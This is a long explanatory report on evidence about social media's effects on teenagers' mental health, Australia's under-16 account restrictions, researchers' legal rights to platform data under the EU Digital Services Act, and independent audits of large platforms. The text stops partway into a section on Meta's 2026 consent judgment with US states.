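Facebook's arrival worsened a mental health index by about 0.085 SD, roughly a fifth of the effect other researchers have estimated for losing a job. Depression accounted for much of the deterioration. The effect was larger among students likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those living off campus, which suggests social comparison was one of the causes.

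Facebook reached more selective colleges first, so the usual assumption that colleges that got it earlier and later would otherwise have changed alike needs evidence. The economists found no sign that the colleges were diverging before Facebook arrived, which supports the assumption but can't rule out another change that happened at the same time.

The study is strong evidence that a social network can harm a student population, including through classmates' use. It provides little evidence about engagement-optimised ranking, because Facebook introduced its News Feed in September 2006, after it had reached these colleges. It also does not clearly support Felton's prediction that studies of whole groups will find larger effects than studies of individuals. The estimate is close in size to the 0.09 SD improvement in well-being when people left Facebook in 2018, but the comparison is rough because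 the product and its users had changed so much.

### Small correlations in large surveys

Most research on teenagers' technology use relies on surveys that ask how much they use it and how they feel. Researchers must make many choices when analysing these surveys, such as which questions measure well-being and which differences between teenagers to adjust for. Two teams can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

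In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) used a *specification curve* to avoid picking a convenient answer. They ran the analysis under a very large number of defensible combinations of choices and reported the whole range of results. Across three surveys with more than 355,000 adolescents in the US and UK, technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. The share explained is the square of the correlation, so this corresponds to a correlation of about −0.06. They reported that wearing glasses had a more negative association with well-being than technology use did, and that eating potatoes had one almost as negative.

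Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues objected that analyses of "technology use" combined social media with television and computer games, and boys with girls. They also argued that some analyses adjusted for things that social media might affect, such as a teenager's relationship with their parents. If social media causes family arguments and the arguments cause depression, then adjusting for arguments hides part of the harm.

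*Specification Curve Analysis Shows That Social Media Use Is Linked to Poor Mental Health* (2022) re-analysed the surveys Orben and Przybylski had used. It found typical associations between −0.11 and −0.24 between girls' social media use and their mental health. At −0.2, social media use would explain 4% of the variation in girls' mental health, ten times Orben and Przybylski's maximum. Girls whose use was two standard deviations higher than others' would score, on average, 0.4 standard deviations lower on mental health.

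The critics were right that an average over all types of screen use is a poor guide to how Instagram use relates to depression in girls. Their re-analysis found a larger correlation, but it could not establish how much of that correlation was due to social media making girls unhappy. Running many analyses doesn't solve this problem, because if unhappy girls go online more, all the analyses would share the same bias.

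### The dispute over teenagers

Haidt, his main research partner Zach Rausch, and Twenge believe that social media is a major cause of the rise in teenage depression since the early 2010s. They point out that the rise was steepest among girls and began as smartphones and Instagram spread. Haidt and Rausch base their 2026 paper, *Social Media Is Harming Young People*, on surveys, experiments, natural experiments and companies' own documents.

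Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, disagrees. Reviewing Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* in *Nature* in 2024, she wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects he describes and found a mix of null, small and inconsistent ones. She thinks the focus on social media distracts from other causes of distress, such as poverty, violence and discrimination. In a 2023 study of Facebook's spread in 72 countries, Matti Vuorre and Przybylski found no evidence that it was associated with widespread psychological harm. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* also cites work from Oxford, Irvine, Stanford and the UK Medical Research Council that found little evidence of a link with mental health.

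Researchers disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Haidt's side emphasises depression, anxiety and self-harm among girls who use social media heavily, while many of the reassuring studies examine life satisfaction or general well-being across whole populations. A country's average life satisfaction could stay level while a minority of its teenage girls became depressed. Clinical records can also mislead. Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie found that changes in screening and record-keeping explained much of an apparent rise in young people's suicide-related hospital visits in New Jersey. More screening can't explain why suicide rates among American teenagers also rose, but suicide is rare and has many causes.

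The two sides also differ on how large an effect has to be to matter. For a parent or regulator deciding whether a product is safe, an average harm of 0.1 SD across millions of girls is serious. An effect would have to be much larger to explain the historical trend. If 10% of teenagers were initially depressed and scores follow a bell curve, doubling that share would take a shift of about 0.44 SD. The effect of Facebook's arrival at colleges would raise the share to only 11.6%. Haidt could reply that today's platforms are more absorbing and affect children from a younger age, which may be true but requires separate evidence.

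Reverse causation is the hardest issue to settle with surveys. Researchers who follow the same teenagers for years can at least check which change comes first, but their answers conflict. Taylor Heffer and colleagues (2019) found that social media use did not predict later depressive symptoms, but that depressive symptoms predicted later social media use among adolescent girls. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025), who followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten, found that increases in a child's social media use preceded increases in depressive symptoms, but not the other way round. Even this order doesn't prove causation, since being bullied at school could first drive a child online and later make them depressed.

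Odgers has the stronger case about the historical trend, because nobody has shown that social media caused most of it. But the evidence on her side does not show that the platforms are safe for teenage girls. Small average correlations are compatible with serious harm to some girls, and the college study's findings are hard to explain as reverse causation, because depressed students did not decide when Facebook would reach their campus.

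### Australia's under-16 restrictions

Since December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. A national rule could in principle get teenagers to leave together, which trials of individuals can't do, but so far most have not left.

Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a University of Newcastle study that surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the restrictions and three months after they began. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. About two-thirds of participants had encountered an age check, most often a request to state their age or provide a photo, and 15–19% reported using a fake account. Daily use was stable at ages 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. If use would otherwise have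 risen among the younger teenagers too, the restrictions may have had a slightly larger effect than the before-and-after figures show. But older teenagers are an imperfect comparison group, because their habits differ and many of their friends may be under 16.

Australia's internet regulator, eSafety, reached a similar conclusion. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten young people in its survey were still using social media in March, and that most children aged 10 to 15 used it as often as before. Their parents had become less aware of what they were doing. The regulator blamed the companies for ineffective age checks. It enforces the rules, so it has a reason to favour that explanation, but the low compliance it found is also embarrassing for the government.

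The restrictions did reduce the number of accounts. The share of children with an account fell from 52% to 42%, with significant declines on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, according to Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). A child without an account may still watch videos, but the platform has less information to personalise them with, so the rule could change what children see even if their screen time stays the same. Neither evaluation has established whether this has happened. There is also little sign so far that children have turned to chatbots instead. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in their use of chatbots.

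The Australian government has defended its social media ban by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Teenagers evade drinking laws too, and researchers judge those laws partly by their effect on harms such as road deaths, so teenagers' continued use of social media does not by itself prove that the ban has failed.

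But the early results can't show whether social media harms teenagers, because so few have stopped using it. Even if quitting entirely improved mental health by 0.12 SD, a ten-percentage-point fall in account ownership might improve the average by only about 0.012 SD, far too little to detect in a survey of 408 people. If enforcement improves, researchers could learn more by comparing children just below and just above the age limit, or by comparing Australian teenagers with those in similar countries without one. The Newcastle team thinks the full effects may take years to emerge.

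## How researchers get platform data

Most of the outside studies described so far relied on data that companies had left open, that volunteers handed over, or that researchers gathered through their own accounts. Since 2018 the companies have closed many of the open sources. The European Union has responded by giving researchers a legal right to platform data, including records that platforms have never published. But more than ten months after the procedure for obtaining those records opened, regulators had not approved any requests.

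### From open interfaces to closed ones

For most of the 2010s, researchers collected posts through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets one program request data from another. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, used Facebook's API to run a personality quiz. The quiz collected data on the roughly 270,000 people who installed it and on their friends, up to 87 million people in all by Facebook's estimate. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

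Facebook had already stopped apps from collecting data about their users' friends when newspapers exposed the Cambridge Analytica affair in March 2018, but it then restricted its other interfaces. Academics now needed the company's approval to use their own software to collect posts and comments from public pages. The scandal also gave platforms a lasting and fair argument against sharing data with universities, because an academic had collected the data.

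Twitter remained the most open of the large platforms. Approved academics could download up to 10 million tweets a month for free, which is one reason so much research on misinformation concerns a network far smaller than Facebook. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that the company withdrew this access in 2023. That year it began charging $5,000 a month for one million tweets, so most universities could no longer afford large or continuous studies. Replication also became harder, because researchers had usually shared the ID numbers of tweets instead of their text, and anyone checking a study had to download the tweets again.

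In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists, fact-checkers and academics had used to follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, improves on it by including view counts, while CrowdTangle counted only reactions, comments and shares. But the Library is only for academic and non-profit researchers, who have to apply, and most newsrooms don't qualify. Reporters at those newsrooms can no longer use Meta's own tool to find out which pages are spreading a false rumour just before an election.

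Researchers who collected data without permission risked bans and lawsuits. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory. Its volunteers installed a browser extension that copied each advert Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing it. Facebook's public archive of political adverts left out much of this targeting information.

In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which cut off their access to CrowdTangle and to the advert archive they had been checking. Facebook said that the extension endangered privacy and that its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to act. An FTC official replied that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for research in the public interest.

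X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its reports on hate speech. The company alleged that the Center had *scraped* X (collected data from its web pages automatically) and had used another organisation's login to an analytics service. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the Center for its criticism. X appealed. Even a lawsuit that fails can deter a small research group, because the group has to pay lawyers long before a court rules.

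### Two rights of access in EU law

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives researchers two rights to access platform data. Both apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. About 25 services qualify, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. ChatGPT recently became one of them, classed as a search engine. To use either right, researchers must be studying "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to elections and civic debate, to minors and to mental well-being.

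| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Anything publicly accessible on the platform, in real time if technically possible | Non-public data, such as records of what each user saw |
| Who can apply | Academics and researchers at non-profit organisations | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the EU country where the platform is established |
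| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days, plus time for the platform's objections |

The route to public data has been open since February 2024 and is faster in principle, but the company that the researcher wants to study decides whether to grant access. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) describes the early problems. Snap's application form had 8 questions and Meta's had 55. Some researchers reported being rejected because they lived outside the EU, although the law requires the risks they study to be in the EU, not the researchers themselves. Other platforms repeatedly asked applicants to narrow their projects. Some people who got access also scraped the same platforms and found that the official data were faulty.

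Approval rates differ widely. Bruns reports that X rejects about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three-quarters. But approval is of little use if the data are incomplete, and researchers have complained of gaps and errors in TikTok's research API. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) record that in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that both TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. The shopping site AliExpress had avoided such a finding on researcher access by making binding commitments that June.

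The Commission went further against X, fining it €120 million in December 2025, the first fine under the DSA. The decision covered misleading blue ticks, an inadequate archive of adverts, and X's treatment of researchers. X's terms of service banned eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, including by scraping, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct its violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). If the plan works, X should reject a smaller share of researchers' applications, and researchers should be able to scrape public posts without breaching its terms of service.

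### How a request for non-public data works

Article 40(4) could give outside researchers much of the data that only insiders have had. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, lists examples of data that researchers can request, including individual users' exposure histories, networks of relationships, the data behind personalised recommendations and the results of A/B tests. A researcher could therefore request the results of an experiment like Project Daisy instead of relying on a leak. The list also includes changelogs for content moderation systems, which might have reduced confusion among readers of the 2020 election studies about Facebook's emergency ranking changes.

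Applicants use an online portal. They can apply to the regulator in their own country, which makes an initial assessment, or directly to the regulator in the platform's country, which takes the decision in either case. For most large platforms that is Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains that each applicant must satisfy seven conditions:

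- affiliation with a research organisation
- independence from commercial interests
- disclosure of the project's funding
- adequate security, confidentiality and protection of personal data
- a request limited to the data and period that the research needs
- a purpose connected with systemic risks in the EU or with measures against them
- a commitment to publish the results free of charge

The condition on limiting the request can affect a study's design. Suppose a team wants to know whether unhappy teenagers see more posts about dieting. The team might not need the text of every post in a teenager's feed, because weekly counts of dieting posts, linked to survey answers by a random code, would test the same hypothesis with much less risk to privacy. But the team would then have to trust the platform's classification of posts, so it might also have a good case for seeing a sample of them.

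If the regulator approves an application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which specifies the data, the dates of access and the security conditions. The platform can object on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that providing them would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. If the objection fails, the platform can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator can decline.

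| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The regulator decides on the application | 80 working days |
| The platform asks for changes to the request | 15 days |
| The regulator decides on those changes | 15 days |
| The platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| The two sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

Seiling and colleagues add these stages up to 175 working days, close to nine months. They describe this as an upper limit, but the process could take longer in practice because the regulator can give itself more than 80 days if it explains why, and mediation does not prevent anyone from going to court. The Irish law firm Matheson, in its note *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, expects case law to develop quickly and advises platforms that they may have to appeal as soon as they receive a request if they believe the researcher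 is not entitled to any data. In Ireland, a refused applicant has 14 days to ask for a review under the *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), as consolidated by the Law Reform Commission.

Researchers must also name the specific data they want, although they cannot see what a platform collects, as Seiling and colleagues point out. To address this, the regulation requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but according to Bruns, Weller described the catalogues so far as highly superficial. Researchers can request data that the catalogues omit, and leaked documents can help them identify it. For instance, the slides of Instagram's survey of bad experiences show that the company has asked users about 22 kinds of problem, so a researcher could request later results.

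The right covers only data that already exist. Platforms do not have to run new experiments, and they can object to a request by showing that they never collected the data. This gives companies a reason to measure less, since they can avoid embarrassing findings by not collecting the data. Regulators could weaken that incentive by using the platforms' separate duty to assess systemic risks. A company with no data on a risk would find it hard to claim that it had assessed that risk properly.

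### The first applications

Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a third researcher, based at two Dutch universities, applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted to study how paid influencers and livestreams on TikTok had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's API did not reliably supply, and for non-public material such as reported content and internal enforcement guidelines. The Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026, almost exactly 80 working days later.

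Goanta and Iamnitchi report in *If at first you don't succeed* that the application failed five of the seven conditions. The team had not proved its members' status, partly because it had submitted documents in a language that is not official in Ireland. The regulator also wanted more information about the team's commercial independence, its security, why it needed the data and the period requested, and what it would publish.

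The researchers accept much of the blame. They had prepared the application like a grant proposal, but a regulator has to make a decision that can survive a court challenge. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They had applied before the Irish regulator published its guidance in February 2026.

The language mistake is easy to correct, but the case is still discouraging. Two of the three had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 should work, so they were better prepared than most applicants will be. If success depends on having a team of lawyers, rich universities will get most of the data. The decision also came more than a year after the Romanian election, and any objections by TikTok would have added to the delay. Researchers will have to rely on public data for questions that arise during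 a campaign.

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, Brandstätter (2026) quotes a Commission official as saying that nobody had yet obtained access but regulators were getting closer after a difficult start. The 80 working days for the latest of those applications ended in the second week of September. On 16 September, Bruns noted that regulators had still approved none, so they must have refused the applications, treated them as incomplete or extended the deadline.

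The law was meant to provide evidence about platforms, but Article 40(4) has so far produced none. Some delay is understandable, because the procedure is new and makes one small country's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, responsible for most of the world's largest platforms. The first approvals will also set precedents, and a careless one could lead to a leak or a lost court case. The regulator has continued to revise its guidance, and had a third version on its website by December 2026.

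### Privacy and trade secrets

While the Commission was drafting the rules, platforms argued that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers could not be trusted to handle them carefully. Bruns, in the notes on Weller's talk, remarks that the same companies regularly sell such data. This is a good response for public posts, which X sells through its API, but a weaker one for a complete record of what somebody watched, which could reveal an illness or sexual orientation even without a name.

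Under the regulation, a regulator can let researchers download harmless data but require them to analyse sensitive data in a *secure processing environment*, a computer system that lets them work on the data but not take the raw data away. Each researcher must have an individual login, and the operator must keep records of who did what. Kogan could pass on the quiz data because he had his own copy, and a secure environment would prevent researchers from having one. The regulation also states that Article 40(4) places a legal obligation on platforms to share the data, which gives them a legal basis under EU privacy law. A platform therefore does not need to ask every user for consent, and it cannot use privacy law as a general reason to refuse.

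The European Commission says that commercial considerations such as trade secrets do not automatically justify refusing access to data, though they can justify stricter conditions. This seems the right compromise for most research on harm. Researchers studying whether a ranking change made teenagers unhappier need the test results, but rarely the code or exact weights that a competitor would want to copy. Cases will be harder when the finding itself is commercially valuable, such as how much engagement a platform loses by adopting a safer ranking, because a secure environment protects the raw data but not the results that researchers have promised to publish.

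Strict security makes errors harder to catch. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that contracts may stop researchers from sharing data with anyone outside the team, including the reviewers who check their work. The platform may also operate the secure environment itself, and it will always extract the data. The data Facebook supplied to Social Science One was missing half the US users. A legal right to data would not by itself have revealed this. However, the regulation requires platforms to supply codebooks, changelogs and other documentation, and it bars them from restricting standard analytical tools unless the regulator has agreed.

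A company that knows the hypothesis could also tamper with the data. Seiling and colleagues note that researchers raised this concern about an early draft of the rules, which required applicants to include an abstract of their project. The final version requires a summary of only the topic, the platform and the data requested, and applicants can explain their reasoning more fully to the regulator. This is an advantage over the 2020 election studies, which Meta's staff helped to design. The protection is limited, because a company could probably guess the hypothesis from some requests, such as one for data on teenagers' exposure to dieting videos.

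### Britain and the United States

Britain has given its regulator strong powers to demand data but has not yet given researchers an equivalent right. In October 2026 TikTok, X and Meta lost a High Court challenge to demands from Ofcom, the communications regulator. The companies must hand over large amounts of data on how they moderate harmful content, including content shown to children (Hudson, 2026, *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom*). Academics cannot use such data to test their own hypotheses, although Ofcom can use them to enforce the law.

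The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the British government to create a system of access for research on online safety. An expert taskforce, co-chaired by Katharine Dommett and by Amy Orben, whose work on teenagers' technology use featured in the last section, has recommended how to proceed. Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, summarises its conclusion that researchers still face significant barriers. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, describes three routes that the taskforce wants to develop together:

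- *Scraping* of public data, first with clearer guidance from regulators and later with legal protection for researchers working in the public interest.
- *Data donation*, with standard formats and eventually a continuous feed from users who agree, instead of occasional downloads of past data.
- An *independent intermediary*, set up by law, that would obtain data from platforms and provide them to researchers.

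The intermediary is the most ambitious proposal and would take the longest. Under the EU system, each team negotiates its own request and has to apply separately to each platform it wants to study. An intermediary could address this weakness by collecting and checking a standard dataset once, then letting many teams use it. The government still has to decide how to fund and govern such a body. Legal protection for scraping would probably help more researchers sooner, although it would not reveal what individual users saw.

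The United States has no general federal law that gives researchers access to platform data. Senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Under earlier versions, the National Science Foundation would have approved research projects and platforms would then have had to supply the data. Those versions also included legal protection for researchers who collect public information responsibly, which would have helped in disputes like the one over the Ad Observatory. Until Congress passes something similar, American academics may have better prospects applying in Dublin under the DSA, which is open to researchers anywhere as long as they study risks in the EU. They could learn a lot from European data about how a ranking system works, but less about how it affects American politics.

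### Meta's planned research foundation

In August 2026 Meta said it would set up a research foundation that would use data from consenting users. The same month, as Boutopoulou notes, it agreed to new protections for American teenagers, such as default time limits and curbs on late-night use of its apps. These were part of a multibillion-dollar settlement that still needed a court's approval. She asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work. A foundation with good records of what teenagers saw, linked to surveys of how they felt, could help show whether they do.

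Meta has tried something similar on a smaller scale. Seiling and colleagues mention a pilot programme with the Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit, that linked platform data to survey answers with participants' consent.

Consent protects privacy, but it can distort the results. Suppose 10% of teenagers see a lot of harmful content, and they are half as likely as others to share their data, perhaps because they would need a parent's permission. They would make up only about 5% of the sample, and researchers who did not correct for this would underestimate the share of teenagers affected by almost half. Very few of the people invited to join the 2020 election studies agreed to take part. Article 40(4) avoids this problem because platforms can share data on users who never volunteered, subject to the regulator's conditions.

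The foundation's independence will depend on who appoints its board, who chooses the projects and whether Meta can withhold data or end the funding. A court could enforce Meta's plan only if a binding document, such as the 2026 consent judgment, required it. The announcement alone would leave Meta free to close the foundation, as it closed CrowdTangle.

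## Audits of platforms by third parties

Accounting and consulting firms completed two rounds of audits inside the platform companies while academics waited for non-public data from the same companies under the DSA. The auditors have access because a law or a settlement requires the company to hire them.

Most of these inspections check compliance, meaning whether a company has done what a rule requires. They do not measure harm, which would require estimating how many people a product has hurt, and how badly. For example, if a rule requires a platform to check users' ages, an auditor can confirm that the check exists and that staff follow the procedure without finding out how many 12-year-olds get past it. A platform can therefore pass its audit while harm increases, or fail because of missing paperwork even though its users are unharmed.

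### Facebook's privacy assessments

The best-known precedent concerns privacy. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised a settlement of charges that Facebook had deceived users about who could see their information. The settlement required Facebook to run a privacy programme and to have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which concluded that the company's privacy controls had worked well enough in the two years to February 2017 to give "reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information.

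Facebook had learned in December 2015, ten months into that period, that Aleksandr Kogan had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, but PwC's opinion was still favourable. PwC examined a written assertion by Facebook's management that the programme met the terms of the order, and tested controls that Facebook had designed. Those controls could all work as described while data leaked through a gap none of them covered. The order did not require PwC to estimate how many people's data had reached outsiders.

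In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had broken the 2012 order. The new order forbids the company to mislead its assessor and lets the FTC remove the assessor. It also requires assessors to gather and test their own evidence instead of relying primarily on what management tells them. In 2023 the FTC said that the assessor under the new order had identified several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The company may have had more faults to find by then, but the contrast with the earlier assessments suggests that what an assessor finds depends on its instructions as well as its integrity.

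### The yearly cycle under the Digital Services Act

The EU has applied a similar model to a much wider set of harms. Article 34 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to assess every year the systemic risks that arise from how they build their services and how people use them (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining systemic risk*). They must consider how likely and how severe each risk is, and how their recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affect it. They must also assess the risks again before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them.

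Article 35 requires the company to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as a change to its ranking. Under Article 37, the company selects and pays an independent auditor to check at least once a year whether it has met these duties and the law's other obligations. The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The company then has one month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not. Within three months of receiving the audit report, it must publish the report along with its risk assessment and its response, although it can remove confidential information.

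Article 34 comes close to requiring a measurement of harm, but the company does the measuring, and the auditor checks whether the company has met its duty. If the company describes a risk only in general terms, the auditor has few figures to test.

Outside readers have found that the assessments lack substance. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) studied three years of assessments from five platforms. Each was more than 100 pages long, but ECNL (2026) concluded that they were too vague to answer central questions about the platforms' effects on fundamental rights. Their structure had improved over the three years, but their content had not. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress in how the first two published sets of assessments dealt with elections and civic discourse.

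### What the auditors tested and how they ruled

The latest complete round of audit reports is from late 2025, as companies were still publishing their 2026 reports at the start of December. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services in that round. KPMG carries out some of these audits itself, so it has an interest in presenting them well. The table gives its figures for the duties on risk and, for comparison, the duty to tell people promptly what the platform decided about content they reported.

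| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how ranking, moderation and other systems affect them, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents, Article 34(3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Reduce the risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Notify people of decisions on reported content, Article 16(5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

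With so few services, 5% is one platform. The platforms did best on keeping documents, which is also the easiest of these duties to check.

Auditors' favourable opinions on risk mostly concerned procedure. John Albert of the University of Amsterdam read all 19 reports from the first round, published in 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) explains that auditors largely checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks, whether it had linked each risk to a countermeasure, and whether its paperwork matched the law's formal requirements. At least three auditors advised their clients to write clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. But they avoided deciding what counts as a "critical impact", which they would have had to do to say that a particular feature should have had an assessment.

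In the 2025 round, auditors usually combined two methods for the risk duties. In a test of *controls*, the auditor checks that the company's own safeguards operate, for example that a manager signs off every risk assessment. In *substantive* testing, the auditor examines the results directly, for example by timing the replies to a sample of user reports.

Sampling can show whether a procedure generally works, but a small sample gives little information about rare harms. An auditor who checks 60 cases and finds no errors can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 5%. Instagram says that content on suicide and self-injury accounts for less than 0.05% of views, so an auditor would need a far larger sample to test that figure.

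KPMG notes that platforms still fail to link their countermeasures to measurable controls. Article 35 requires these measures to be effective, but an auditor who confirmed that TikTok's 60-minute reminder appeared on time would have tested only whether the company had introduced it. The tests described in Kentucky's complaint suggest that the reminder had very little effect.

Audits of ranking have the same limitation. Articles 27 and 38 require platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and to give users some choice over them. KPMG counted no negative opinions on these articles in 2025, down from 13–25% the year before, although auditors still wanted more detail on how platforms weight the parameters. A platform could comply fully by disclosing that it counts a comment as five likes, but the audit would not establish whether that weight spreads political hostility.

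### Auditors who declined to conclude

In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on the risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, all of which the European Commission was investigating. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had advised that auditors should often withhold a conclusion on a duty under investigation, because the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

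The concern about evidence is understandable, but auditors rarely see everything, and they could state an opinion on the evidence they have. Withholding an opinion also leaves a gap in the audits of the companies the Commission has most reason to suspect, since those are the ones it tends to investigate. In the 2025 round, Facebook and Instagram did not receive an overall opinion.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, instead issued negative opinions on how the company assessed and reduced risks, even though the Commission was already investigating X. It found basic gaps in X's analysis of its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data. X said it had assessed data-related risks separately, but did not produce the assessment. FTI also objected that X had counted its policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" only as a safeguard. The policy leaves more borderline posts up but limits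 how far they spread, and leaving them online could also create a risk.

X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission might reach a different conclusion. It then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, and BDO reached no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating. The DSA allows platforms to change auditors, and regular rotation can protect an auditor's independence. But FTI's opinion had been critical, and BDO's audit did not establish that X's risk management had improved.

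Such a change can also make the overall results look better. KPMG reports that negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6% of the total between the two rounds, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. The positive, qualified and negative shares add up to 100% in each year, so they seem to exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. If an auditor moves a duty from "negative" to "no conclusion", the positive share rises even if the company has done nothing. Platforms probably made some real progress, since many had set up formal risk processes for the first time, but the totals do not show how much.

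### The Commission's findings on TikTok and Meta

In 2026 the European Commission reached preliminary conclusions on three of the services on which auditors had declined to rule. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations could harm users' physical and mental well-being (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July it reached a similar view of Facebook and Instagram, finding, for example, that Meta had failed to consider certain design features, including autoplay and infinite scroll (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

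*Instagram and Facebook hook users with addictive design, Commission finds* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Meta disregarded data on how much time teenagers spent on its apps at night. An auditor who checked only whether Meta had a documented process might have missed this, because a company can follow its process while leaving out inconvenient data.

TikTok and Meta both reject the European Commission's conclusions. TikTok called them "categorically false" (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*). Meta said the Commission had not accurately taken into account the "significant steps we've taken to protect teens" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026, *European Commission issues preliminary finding*). The companies can still contest the evidence, and Meta could be fined up to 6% of its annual turnover if the Commission confirms its view.

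These findings also concern compliance. The Commission concluded that the companies had not looked hard enough for harm or done enough to prevent it, but it did not estimate how many teenagers the apps had harmed. Night-time use is also an ambiguous sign of harm, because a teenager may lose sleep by using Instagram or may open it because she can't sleep. But Meta could not tell which explanation was right without examining the data, so leaving the data out was a serious omission in either case.

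On 3 December the Commission made a comparable finding about fraudulent adverts, this time with evidence on exposure. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* (2026) reports that millions of deceptive adverts had generated billions of impressions across the EU. The Commission concluded that Meta had not properly assessed how likely or how severe the harm was. Its count of impressions gives some idea of the scale of the risk Meta was supposed to estimate, though it does not measure how much money people lost.

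Court cases provide another way to check a company's risk assessments. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), by researchers at Georgetown University, compares Meta's and TikTok's EU assessments with internal documents from US litigation. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's summary of the comparison, *Measuring Risk I*, reports significant gaps between the companies' public claims about reducing risks and the evidence of how they handled them.

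Every year, without waiting for a lawsuit, auditors could ask a platform for a list of all its studies and regular metrics on teenagers' well-being, then check which ones its risk assessment used. If Meta had surveyed teenagers about unwanted sexual advances and the assessment did not mention the results, auditors could report the omission without deciding how many such advances are acceptable.

### The consent judgment between Meta and US states

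The United States has no equivalent of the DSA's yearly audits, but a settlement has created a more demanding audit for Meta. In August 2026, less than ten days into a trial in California, the company denied the allegations but agreed to pay 52 state and territorial attorneys general up to about $17 billion and to change its products for teenagers. The judge signed the consent judgment on 26 August, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

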